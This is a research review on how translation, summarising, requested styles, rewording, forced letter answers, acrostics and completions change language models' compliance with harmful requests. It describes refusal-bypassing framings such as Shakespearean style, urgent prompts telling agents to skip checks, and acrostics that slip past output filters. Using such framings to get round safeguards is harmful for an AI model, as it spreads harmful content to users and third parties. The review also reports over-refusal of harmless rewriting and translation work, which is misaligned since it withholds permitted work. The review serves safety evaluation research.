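A more obvious worry is that a machine wrote the passages. To check whether this mattered, Chu and colleagues had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, then compared the 184 rewrites that remained harmful with their originals. The results were nearly identical, with GPT-5.2 averaging 3.27 harmful responses per real post and 3.20 per rewritten one. This is good evidence that machine-written wording makes little difference, but weaker evidence that the main passages resemble what people actually paste into a chatbot, because those passages answered invented questions and had no human original. Chu and colleagues advise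 caution about the absolute rates for this reason.

Their experiments on causes were narrower than the main test. Besides the source of knowledge, they varied the length and arrangement of the harmful text and whether the prompt asked for a safety check first. Asking for the check sharply reduced harmful answers. All these experiments used passages from the hate category, where models produced the fewest harmful answers in the main test, and the harmful response rates cover only the six older models. The causes may differ for the newer models and for violent material, which models processed most readily.

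### What new harm does a translation add?

Chu and colleagues point out that a translation can reach new people, even though the person asking for it already has the text. For example, a French version of an English text about ways to bully someone could do harm in French-speaking communities. The size of the harm depends on whether the new readers could have got the text anyway, which the experiment did not measure.

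Translation researchers have a measure that comes closer. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation systems for 1,600 languages, defines added toxicity as the increase from the source text to its translation. A classifier gives each text a raw score z. Because the classifier treats some languages more harshly than others, the researchers subtract μ, the average score of harmless sentences in the same language:

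- added toxicity = (z of translation − μ of its language) − (z of source − μ of its language).

If an angry restaurant review scores 1.5 above the English baseline and its French version scores 1.6 above the French one, the translation has added 0.1. *Omnilingual MT* tested two of its own systems and two others, including the general-purpose model Gemma-3-27B, and concluded that all four reliably preserve the toxicity of the source. A faithful translation of one of Chu and colleagues' passages would therefore have an added toxicity near zero but still count as a harmful response. The main reason to worry about a translation is that it reaches new readers, and neither measure counts them. The *Omnilingual MT* result suggests that people can get faithful translations of toxic text from ordinary translation software, so they gain less when a chatbot agrees to translate it.

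Explaining and extending are different because the model can add information the user did not have. For these tasks, comparing the answer with the passage would be more informative than labelling the answer alone. The groundedness scores give some indication of how the two compare. When GPT-5.2 extended a passage, its flagged answers scored 4.14, the lowest of the nine models on that task, so it probably added more of its own material than the others did. The score cannot show whether the additions were harmful or merely padding.

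Some researchers count translating harmful text as a success. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) studied systems that find toxic posts in many languages by first translating them into English. If the model refuses to translate a toxic post, the system fails because the post never reaches the detector. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, also count a refusal to translate a dangerous-sounding question as over-refusal. Agreeing to translate can therefore raise a model's score in one study and lower it in another, and no one has settled whether models should refuse such tasks.

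### The same question in 2023 and 2024

Before these models existed, researchers had already found that safety varies with the task. In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 to perform ordinary language-processing tasks on harmful documents. They recorded how often the model did the task, using stock phrases to identify refusals, and scored the harmfulness of the output separately. Of 1,000 documents chosen for variety, the 7-billion-parameter model summarised 31.6% but translated only 10.1%. Google's Gemini Pro, tested on 100 of the documents, summarised 28 and translated 4.

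Chu and colleagues found the reverse, with models translating harmful text more often than they summarised it. The two studies used different models, passages and scoring, any of which could explain the difference. The conflicting results make it unlikely that safety training inherently fails most on translation. The task on which it fails most seems to depend on how developers trained the particular model.

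Two of the other tasks in the 2023 study are more informative about what triggered the refusals. Restoring capital letters to a lower-case document changes only its form, so the output contains everything in the source. Llama 2 did this for 24.3% of the documents. It labelled the sentiment of only 19.2%, even though a label of "positive" or "negative" is almost harmless. If refusal had depended on how harmful the output would be, the model should have labelled sentiment nearly every time and rarely restored capitals. Fu and colleagues likewise found no strong relation between the harmfulness of a task's output and how often the model refused the task.

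Their explanation is that instruction tuning had taught the models to summarise and translate long documents, while safety training consisted mostly of short questions. This applies the mismatched generalisation of *Jailbroken* to everyday tasks. As the explanation predicts, the models processed long harmful documents more often than short ones in most tasks. Chu and colleagues also read 500 examples from a large public collection of human preference data and found none that resembled a translation task. That collection is old, though, and companies do not publish the data used to train models such as GPT-5.2. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) provide more direct support in *Cross-Task Defense*. They trained models on harmful documents paired with ordinary tasks, and the models then handled such documents much more safely.

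*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) compared how 13 models write with how they judge. It presented 1,442 harmful requests in three forms: a plain request, a choice between a harmful answer and a refusal, and a request to judge whether a given answer was safe. It did not test translation or summarising. GPT-4 Turbo never gave a harmful answer to the plain requests, but it chose the wrong option 6.5% of the time and misjudged safety 15.1% of the time. Llama 3's failure rates on the same three tests were 2.1%, 66.1% and 43.0%.

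This is the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that was safest in Chu and colleagues' test. It did worse than guessing on the two-way choice, so a model that rarely produces harmful text can still be bad at telling it from harmless text. Part of the failure may come from the format, since the model could answer only with the name of an option. Mou and colleagues counted a refusal to choose as a failure, and such refusals accounted for 13.9 percentage points of the 31.6% failure rate of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

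Letting the models reason before choosing raised the failure rate on the two-way choice for 11 of the 13, including Claude 3 Haiku, which went from 4.3% to 13.9%. That counts somewhat against the idea that a formal rule weakens harm judgment by leaving no room for reasoning. But these were 2024 models prompted to reason, and developers have since trained models specifically to do so.

### Signs from newer models

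Evidence on more recent models is scattered, and most of it comes from studies done for other purposes. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, draft or improve social media posts on subjects such as abortion and gun control. The models refused in only a few cases, because of offensive content. The posts were real but far milder than Chu and colleagues' passages, so the result mostly shows that models will polish a heated political opinion.

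The study also suggests that the user doesn't supply all of the meaning when a model polishes a text. The system prompt told the models to preserve each post's voice and meaning, but they still shifted the opinion it expressed. Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards support on every topic except atheism.

Refusal rates for rougher text vary widely. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 8% of requests to translate posts written by internet users. On two collections of posts, it refused most often when the prompt told it to keep the profanity, which is a reasonable instruction to a translator but may have made the request look worse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech to remove the toxicity. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 on one dataset to 32.5% for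 Mixtral on another, though doing the task would have made the text less harmful. As with Llama 2 and sentiment, these refusals seem to depend on how the input looks, since the highest rates came from the dataset with the most names of social groups.

Models seem mostly to comply when the material is severe. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Claude Opus to translate 199 harmful prompts from English into five Indian languages. An automatic metric scored the quality of all 995 translations, and only 4 were still slightly below the threshold after a second attempt. A refusal would probably have scored badly, so Claude seems to have translated nearly all of the prompts. These were test prompts rather than long passages, and the score measures general fluency and accuracy, so it could miss a translation that made a request slightly less harmful.

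*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open safety classifier whose developers used language models to translate harmful training examples. One model refused in Swahili, and a keyword check written for English accepted the refusal as a translation. The developers therefore added a detector for refusals in any language and a second model to reject translations that softened the request. A softened translation would count as safe in Chu and colleagues' test and as a completed task in the 2023 test, although the model has neither refused nor done what the user asked.

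Automated checks for softening are unreliable in less common languages. In a trial with Amharic, the second model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, and the developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Repeating Chu and colleagues' experiment in such languages will probably require human readers.

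## Do requested styles and formats raise harmful compliance?

A user who asks for a translation or a summary supplies the harmful text, but more often the user supplies only a request. A style or format can then apply to either the request or the answer. "Explain how bread rises, as a poem" is a plainly worded request for an answer in verse. A user could instead write the request in verse and accept any kind of answer. Only the first is a constrained writing task, because the second sets no rule for the output. Studies of these two cases have produced quite different results.

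### Taking the style out of a request

Many harmful prompts in standard safety tests already specify a style or format. The harmless prompt "Create a list of healthy snacks" combines a style phrase ("create a list of") with a core intent ("healthy snacks") in the same way. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) asked whether models respond differently to a harmful intent when a style phrase accompanies it.

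The researchers took prompts from seven public test sets and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its core intent, using only words from the original. Another model checked that the short version followed from the long one, and the researchers read 100 pairs themselves. They discarded the 4% of prompts that had no style phrase to remove, which left 2,134 pairs. They gave these to 36 models from seven families, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

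The harmful response rate was higher with the style phrase in 32 of the 36 models, and the overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). Two other judge models gave closely matching results. The rise was largest in the Mistral family, while the Llama and Gemma families showed small rises or falls. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the rise. All 36 models date from 2025 or earlier, though, and all but GPT-4o-mini are open-weight with at most 70 billion parameters.

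Xiao and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the more susceptible models. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights some parts of a text more heavily than others as it processes it. For each prompt, they calculated:

- attention difference = average attention to the style words − average attention to the intent words.

Models with a larger attention difference tended to show a larger rise in harmful responses. The rank correlation across 35 models was 0.456, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Squaring it gives about 0.21, so one ranking accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the other. The comparison excludes GPT-4o-mini because its attention is not public. The evidence is weaker than 35 data points would suggest, because models from the same family resemble each other. For example, Mistral models were high on both measures and Gemma models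 were low on both. The correlation also disappeared in two of the seven test sets, and researchers dispute whether attention weights explain behaviour at all.

The OLMo models' instruction-tuning data is public, so Xiao and colleagues could count how often two-word sequences from the style phrases appeared in it. The sequences were more common when the style phrase had led to a harmful answer. Perhaps a model trained on thousands of harmless requests beginning "create a list of" learns to answer requests that begin that way.

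### Is a bare phrase a fair baseline?

The phrase "healthy snacks" does not clearly ask for anything. A model might define the term or ask what the user wants, and a judge would count neither response as harmful even if the topic were dangerous. Adding "create a list of" could therefore raise the harmful response rate just by making the request clear.

Another possible problem is that most of the shortened prompts in the published examples are commands, not noun phrases. Shortening would turn the question "How can I bake bread?" into the command "Bake bread". In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests into eight grammatical forms and found that models answered questions more readily than commands with the same meaning. Some of the rise that Xiao and colleagues attribute to style may therefore come from this difference in grammar.

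Some of the deleted words also affect the meaning of the request, not only its style. If we cut "write a program that" from "write a program that sorts my photos", we change what the user receives. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for text about harmful topics but complied much more often with matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

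A smaller test by Xiao and colleagues helps show how much clarity matters. They picked 50 harmful intents by hand and added six style demands to each. Asking for a list raised the harmful response rate by 1.5 points on average, while asking for Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7. Every version was a complete request, so the six increases should have been similar if clarity were the whole explanation. Turning an intent into a complete request seems to add little to the rate, unless asking for a list also makes models more careful, which seems unlikely.

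The objection therefore weakens the result of 32 in 36, but there is still evidence that some styles matter. A better baseline would be a plain but complete request, such as "Tell me about healthy snacks".

### Training on lists and poems

A training experiment avoids the problem by comparing a model's answers to the same prompts before and after training. Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless instructions and made several versions of the set: one with requests for lists, one with requests for poems, one with the original mixture of styles, and one with no style phrases. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each version and tested every copy on harmful prompts in every style.

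All the training raised the harmful response rate somewhat, a known side effect of fine-tuning on harmless data, but the rate rose sharply when the test style matched the training style. Training on lists also caused the largest increase in other styles, and training on mixed styles caused the smallest increase overall. Replacing part of the list or poem data with plain instructions removed much of the effect.

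After training on instructions that began with "Create a list to", the model also became more likely to comply with harmful requests that asked for a list in other words, so it had learned more than the opening phrase. Training on instructions that merely began with "Create" had a much smaller effect.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained three models on 10,000 harmless examples in each style. The table shows the change in the harmful response rate in percentage points. The first column of figures compares the six styles with bare intents for the 36 models without extra training. The other columns compare each model's rate before and after training, on prompts in the style it was trained on.

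| Style demanded | 36 models, against the bare intent | Qwen2.5-3B, after training | Llama-3.1-8B, after training | Gemma-3-12B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +1.5 | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Code | +3.5 | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |
| Legal document | +5.1 | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Poem | +10.2 | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +13.4 | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |

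The same training affected models very differently. Training on news stories raised Qwen's harmful compliance rate by 39.7 points and Gemma's by only 1.6. The figures for Shakespearean English are small or negative partly because of a ceiling effect. The researchers note that models often complied with harmful requests in that style before any training.

These results are hard to explain by familiarity alone. The overlap with OLMo's data and the training experiment both suggest that a form becomes risky when a model has seen a lot of it. Yet the largest rise in harmful compliance in untrained models came from Shakespearean English, which must be rare in ordinary instruction data. Mismatched generalisation, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, would predict this, because safety training is unlikely to include refusals of requests for Shakespearean English.

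Both findings make sense if harmful compliance in a given form depends on the ratio of refusals to helpful answers in that form in a model's training data. Thousands of harmless lists with no refusals would then raise harmful compliance, and so would a style that safety training never covered. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues prevented most of the damage by adding 50 refusals in the matching style.

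### Changing the wording and leaving the answer free

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, studied the wording of the request. They took 370 harmful intents from two public test sets and wrote each in five surface forms:

- the original English;
- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into a distant language such as Finnish and back;
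- a Chinese translation;
- English with some of the noun phrases in Chinese;
- an indirect or hypothetical question.

The researchers prepared every version in advance, so all five models received the same words. None of the versions required a particular style of answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer gave useful help with something harmful, and its judgments agreed well with a human annotator's on 185 answers, including those in Chinese.

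Averaged over the five models, the harmful response rate was 12.4% for the original wording, 12.5% for Chinese, 11.1% for the paraphrase, 10.5% for mixed English and Chinese, and 7.9% for the indirect question. The indirect questions may look safer than they are because the rewriting sometimes softened the request. The judge found that only 82.4% of them kept the original intent, compared with 92 to 94% for the other rewordings.

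Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording (four rewordings on each of five models) were statistically significant, and in five of those the rewording made harmful answers less common. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where the answers to 24 intents became unsafe and the answers to 2 became safe, which raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 13.5%.

Wording may still have had an effect in the other 14 comparisons. The statistical test uses only the intents whose outcome changed, typically 26 per comparison, so it could reliably detect an effect only if at least about 78% of the changes went in the same direction.

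A lower refusal rate did not always mean more harmful responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests and 58.6% of the Chinese ones, but its harmful response rate also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. The researchers limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut some off before they reached anything harmful.

### Counting every intent that fails

An average can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a cinema wants its chatbot never to reveal a film's ending, and a tester asks about ten films, wording the question three ways.

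| Wording | Films whose endings it reveals | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 2 | 20% |
| Paraphrase | 2 and 3 | 20% |
| French | 4 | 10% |
| At least one of the three | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 40% |

On average, paraphrasing makes no difference and French makes the chatbot safer. But someone who tries all three wordings gets four endings, twice as many as with the best single wording. Zhou and colleagues calculate this in the same way:

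- Union = intents that fail under at least one wording ÷ all intents. Here it is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%.
- New exposure = intents that are safe in the original wording but fail under another ÷ all intents. Here it is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%, from films 3 and 4.

The union can never be lower than the rate for the original wording, so finding that it is higher proves little. Some of the increase could come from asking more times. A chatbot that answers at random would eventually reveal more endings even if the tester repeated the same question.

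To measure the noise floor, the tester asks about all ten films five times in the original wording and counts the films that were safe the first time but fail on a repeat. If none fail, the noise floor is 0%, and the new exposure of 20% must come from the wording. If only film 3 fails, the floor is 10%, and luck could explain half of the new exposure.

Zhou and colleagues ran this check on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 with temperature, which controls randomness, set to 0. DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in wording 98% of the time, but neither model gave a newly unsafe answer to any of the 370 intents. The table shows the main results as percentages. The last column comes from a separate test with 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

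| Model | Original wording | Worst single wording | Union of five | New exposure | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

Every model failed on more intents across all five wordings combined than under its worst single wording. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model has no measured noise floor, so we can't tell how much of its gap is noise.

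A floor of zero is also unusual. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, also at temperature 0. Across five runs with identical wording, 5% to 12% of the prompts received different labels. These figures are not directly comparable, because they include changes in either direction and changes to or from a middle category, "partial". Some of the changes also came from the judge rather than the model. At temperature 1.0, the figure rose to 12% to 24%, so wording probably doesn't cause some of the variation people see in ordinary use.

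The last column makes it harder to conclude that rewording makes models less safe. Models switched to refusing harmless prompts about as often as they switched to giving unsafe answers to harmful ones, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 the switch to refusal was more common. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts cover different topics. Still, a general loss of caution would not make models refuse harmless requests more often.

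### Verse, grammar and urgency

According to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), researchers at Icaro Lab in Italy found that models complied surprisingly often with harmful requests written as verse. This is weak evidence about prompts that ask the model to write a poem. When Xiao and colleagues required a poem in the answer, the harmful response rate rose in only 19 of 36 models.

Grammar had a much larger effect on the models that Klerings and colleagues tested than any of the rewordings in the study by Zhou and colleagues. In all 16 models, the least-refused grammatical form drew harmful responses 15 to 71 percentage points more often than commands did. Much of the difference between the studies comes from how they count. Klerings and colleagues made ten attempts at each prompt and counted a failure if any attempt produced a harmful answer. For Gemma-2-2B, the rise was 60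 points on that measure but 24 points when the model gave a single answer without randomness. Even 24 points is large, and the difference in models probably matters too, since most of those Klerings and colleagues tested were smaller.

Klerings and colleagues also examined the training data of three open model families and found that 59 to 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the stage of training. Commands were therefore the most common form in training, and they were also the form that models refused most reliably. This only partly fits the idea that models need to see refusals of a given form of request in training to refuse requests in that form. In two of the three families, the safety examples were more evenly divided between commands and questions, but the models still complied more with questions.

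Wording may also affect what models do with tools. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) wrote 52 harmful tasks in six Korean forms, such as polite, indirect and urgent, and gave them to three Qwen3 models. The models produced no unsafe text in response to any form, but they sometimes took unsafe actions when they had tools. Qwen3-32B did so in 1.9% of runs with polite requests and 15.4% with urgent ones. The urgent version also included an instruction to skip procedural checks. When Kim removed it, unsafe actions were still more common than with a neutral request, but the differences were not statistically significant.

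Kim's finding of no unsafe text is doubtful because it relied on a list of typical phrases to detect such text. When Zhou and colleagues tried a similar detector, it missed most of the unsafe answers.

Kim's results show the same scattered pattern of failures. In a follow-up test with four forms, Qwen3-32B took an unsafe action on 12 of the 52 tasks under the worst form, and on 21 under at least one of the four. Kim ran each form three times with some randomness, so the four forms together had four times as many chances to fail as any one form. Without a measure of how much the results vary by chance, we cannot tell how many of the nine extra tasks failed because of the wording.

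### When the answer must be a single letter

The strictest format constraint in these studies limits the model's answer to one letter. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, took a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security and removed the answer options to create open-ended versions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused when open-ended.

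Either the options or the instruction to reply with a letter might have caused this. To find out which, the researchers kept the question and options the same and added or removed the instruction. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended and answered correctly when they were multiple choice, the probability that its reply would start like a refusal was about 0.5 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The instruction had the same effect whether it came from the user or from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern on a smaller set of 40 questions.

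This is good evidence that requiring a particular answer format can suppress refusal. It also fits the idea of competing objectives, because any refusal would break the format rule. The user has already supplied four possible answers and the model only identifies the right one, which limits the harm. But Llama did so with a probability of about 0.75, so it gave information that it usually declined to provide in prose. A useful follow-up would add a fifth letter for declining to answer. If the model chose it often, that would mean the original format had suppressed refusal mainly by leaving the model no way to refuse.

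Most formats are much looser than this. A model can refuse in a list, a JSON file or a poem, so we cannot assume that these formats would have the same effect.

Multiple-choice tests can be misleading in other ways. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared five models on identical questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the models scored 4.8 points better on a test of social bias and 19.6 points better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the others, so the differences may partly reflect the scoring. The tests did not measure compliance with harmful requests, but the results add to the evidence from Mou and colleagues that a model's safety score in one format is a poor guide to its score in another.

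### Why small averages and particular failures go together

The two main studies conflict less than they appear to. Xiao and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose in nearly every model, but in their smaller test, asking for a list raised it by only 1.5 points on average. Most of the wordings that Zhou and colleagues tested differed from each other by about that much.

Suppose a model refuses when its estimate of harm passes a threshold, and each change of form moves that estimate slightly, in a direction that is hard to predict. The model's decision would change only for requests near the threshold. Some of these would change from refusal to compliance and others from compliance to refusal, so the average compliance rate would change little. But the share of requests that the model complies with in at least one form would grow as more forms are tried. For the same reason, the model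 would refuse some harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones when their form changes.

Some of the data support this account. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the five wordings had failed independently, 26 to 58% of intents would have failed under at least one of them. The actual range was 12 to 28%, so the same intents must have tended to fail repeatedly, as borderline ones would. Larsen also found that instability was concentrated in certain topics, with models making unstable decisions on 89% of requests for copyrighted text, where the harm is debatable, and on none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

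However, small shifts around a threshold cannot explain the largest effects. Training on harmless legal documents raised Llama's harmful response rate by 56.7 points, and instructing it to reply with a letter removed most of its refusals. These changes shifted responses to many requests in the same direction, so an average is enough to detect them.

Different wordings expose different failures, so tests need to use several. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, a single wording revealed, on average, 53% of the intents that produced a failure under at least one of five wordings. Two wordings revealed 73% and three revealed 85%. Those percentages apply only to these five wordings, three of which relied on machine translation, and a more varied set would probably reveal further failures.

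## What is known about required words, acrostics and completions?

Required words, acrostics and supplied openings restrict a model's choice of words more than most of the styles and formats discussed so far, and there is much less evidence about them. No published experiment appears to compare how often a model writes something harmful with and without a required word list or an acrostic. The nearest result for acrostics concerns software filters, not a model's judgment. Research on completions is more extensive and goes back to 2020, but most of it measures how toxic the continuations are without comparing them with responses to a plain request.

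### Required words

Some papers have studied both word lists and harm, but separately. Nakshatri and colleagues tested required words on CommonGen, and tested harmlessness on separate conversations in which people try to get harmful answers from an assistant. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022) also used CommonGen for required words and a different task for toxicity. CommonGen draws on image captions, and *Controlled Language Generation for Language Learning Items* (2022), which used it for training, reports no objectionable content, though without an exhaustive check. Lists like "dog, frisbee, throw" give a model little opportunity to write anything harmful.

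A proper test would need more alarming words, but even those rarely force a harmful sentence. Given "poison", "aunt" and "tea", a model can write "My aunt keeps the rat poison well away from the tea." One large dataset shows how weak the link is between words and harm. *ROBBIE* (2023) describes 197,628 short texts, each containing at least one term from lists of words associated with toxicity or bias. Some carry a toxic label and others don't. (The labels are imperfect, since some came from a longer comment and may not fit the sentence taken from it.)

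Text can also be toxic without containing any banned words. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) blocked GPT-2, an early language model, from producing any word on a list of profanities and slurs. They gave it the openings of toxic sentences and sampled 25 continuations of each. At least one continuation was toxic for 88% of the openings without the filter and 81% with it. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text lowered the figure to 59%. A classifier decided what was toxic, and such classifiers rely heavily on swear words, so the filter's true benefit may have been even smaller.

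A test of word lists needs one score for following the rule and another for harm. Even on harmless tasks, a model can follow a rule more often while giving worse answers. In *Don't Say It!*, a study of the party game Taboo, telling Gemma-3-4B which words to avoid produced valid descriptions 91.2% of the time. Steering the model's internal activity away from those words, without mentioning them, produced valid descriptions only about 56% of the time. Yet the steered descriptions were easier to guess. A judge model's top ten guesses included the answer for 21.1% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions written under instruction. Yoon and colleagues compared three matched pairs of OLMo 3 models. In each pair, the version with additional training on program-checked rewards met more constraints but gave worse answers.

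Alarming words might make a model refuse more often. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmful prompts that eight models had previously answered and added an irrelevant, harmful-sounding word to the end. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. Adding the ten words that most affected Qwen3.5-4B to harmless prompts raised its refusals by 37 points compared with neutral words. In nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

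These words were in the prompt, but the model did not have to use them. A required-words task also puts its list in the prompt, so an alarming list could cause over-refusal even when a harmless sentence is easy to write. But the instruction to use the words gives them an obvious purpose, which might reduce the effect. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Two messages in one acrostic

An acrostic carries one message in its sentences and another in the first letters of its lines. For example, the first letters of these four lines spell ANNA: "All morning it rained, / Now the garden is bright. / Nobody has swept the path, / And a robin hops along it." The sentences describe a garden after rain, so someone who judged only the sentences would miss the name. An insult could be hidden the same way in equally innocent sentences.

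A fourteen-line acrostic has only fourteen initials, enough to spell a name, a slur or a short slogan but not detailed instructions. If the sentences themselves are harmful, a model can detect the harm by judging them directly, and the question is whether the spelling rule makes it less likely to refuse. A good experiment would have to test both harmful initials and harmful sentences.

The only direct evidence on acrostics comes from *SpatialJB* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which found that automated checks on a model's output can miss harmful text laid out as an acrostic. Unlike these checks, a model asked to write an acrostic usually doesn't have to find the hidden word, because the user states it. The model may still fail to judge the word properly.

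Software can search for acrostics when nobody has stated the word. Fedchin, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *AcrosticSleuth*, built a tool for literary scholars that first reduces a text to the initial letters of its lines or paragraphs. It then considers every run of letters up to a set length and gives each run s a rank:

- rank = P(s | acrostic) ÷ P(s | no acrostic).

The top of the fraction is the probability of the letters as language. The tool tries every way of splitting the run into words and parts of words, and uses a simple language model to find the most probable split. The bottom is the probability of getting the letters by chance, calculated by multiplying together the frequencies with which words begin with each letter.

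Nobody knows how common acrostics are, so the tool cannot calculate the probability that a given run is deliberate, but it can still rank the runs. By Bayes' theorem, when acrostics are very rare, the ratio of two runs' probabilities of being deliberate is almost exactly the ratio of their ranks, because the unknown frequency cancels out.

Suppose, for illustration, that 12% of words begin with A and 2% with N. The chance of initials spelling ANNA by accident is then 0.12 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.12, or about 0.0000058. If the language model gives ANNA a probability of 0.0001, its rank is about 17. Now suppose the next three initials are B, E and L, which begin 5%, 2% and 3% of words. The chance of ANNABEL is about 0.00000000017. Even if the language model gives ANNABEL a tenth of ANNA's probability, its rank is about 58,000. Longer words rank far higher because they are much less likely to appear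 by chance.

The tool found that the first letters of the first fourteen paragraphs of Thomas Hobbes's *The Elements of Law* spell THOMAS OF HOBBES, which scholars had apparently never noticed. It ranked a much-discussed acrostic in Virgil's *Aeneid*, MARS, very low, mainly because the word is short. On texts from the online library Wikisource, its best F1 scores were 0.39 for French, 0.59 for English and 0.66 for Russian, out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of real acrostics that a tool finds with the share of its reported acrostics that are real.

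These results are useful for scholars, who can read through a list of candidates, but an automatic safety check would need to be more reliable. Many insults and names are as short as MARS. The tool also doesn't check the first letters of words and sentences, and Fedchin and colleagues point out that writers can always invent another way to hide a message. Even when the tool finds the right letters, something else has to judge what they mean, preferably alongside the sentences, because an innocent poem and an innocent name could together mock someone.

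### Continuing someone else's sentence

The first tests of completions used models that had no safety training. Gehman and colleagues collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, choosing equal numbers from four levels of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. Models continued the first halves, and Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, estimated the probability that a reader would find each continuation toxic. The researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as toxic.

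GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the non-toxic ones. If every non-toxic opening carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance per attempt would be enough to produce the 50% figure, since 1 − 0.973^25 ≈ 0.50. But the risk varied, and some non-toxic openings, such as those that ended with an opening quotation mark, were especially likely to lead to toxic text.

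Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, used short templates such as "The woman dreams of being a ___". They combined 15 templates with 28 terms for people, which gave 420 openings in each of six languages, and looked up each model's likeliest completions in a dictionary of hurtful words:

- HONEST score = hurtful completions ÷ (number of openings × completions per opening).

On average, 4.3% of completions were scored as hurtful. The score relies on a word list, and a listed word does not always make a sentence hurtful. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) used a toxicity classifier on completions of these templates and found that it, too, flagged some that did not insult the person in the opening. In one of them, a bride was the victim of a serious offence.

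Later studies show that training can greatly change the results. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. On toxic openings, the toxicity rate was 98.75% for the base version and 62.79% for the instruction-tuned version. On non-toxic openings, the rates were 20.33% and 2.58%. (The paper describes these rates as average scores, but on toxic openings they exceed the reported maximum scores, so they are probably the shares of openings that led to toxic text.) In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which used another dataset, four small instruction-tuned models gave toxic responses to between 33.7% and 39.5% of prompts.

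Training a model to reason can undo some of this improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,200 toxic openings from the 2020 collection. Expected toxicity averaged 17.72% for instruction-tuned models, 41.93% for versions trained on written-out reasoning, and 31.37% for versions trained to reason by reinforcement learning. When the system prompt prohibited toxic text, the figures were 13.46%, 40.89% and 20.89%. This suggests that models can produce more toxic completions when developers train them only for better reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies' models, whose training also covers safety.

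New results will soon be harder to compare with these because the Perspective API scoring service will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. Researchers can rescore saved continuations with another classifier, but a score of 0.5 from that classifier may not mean the same thing as 0.5 from Perspective API.

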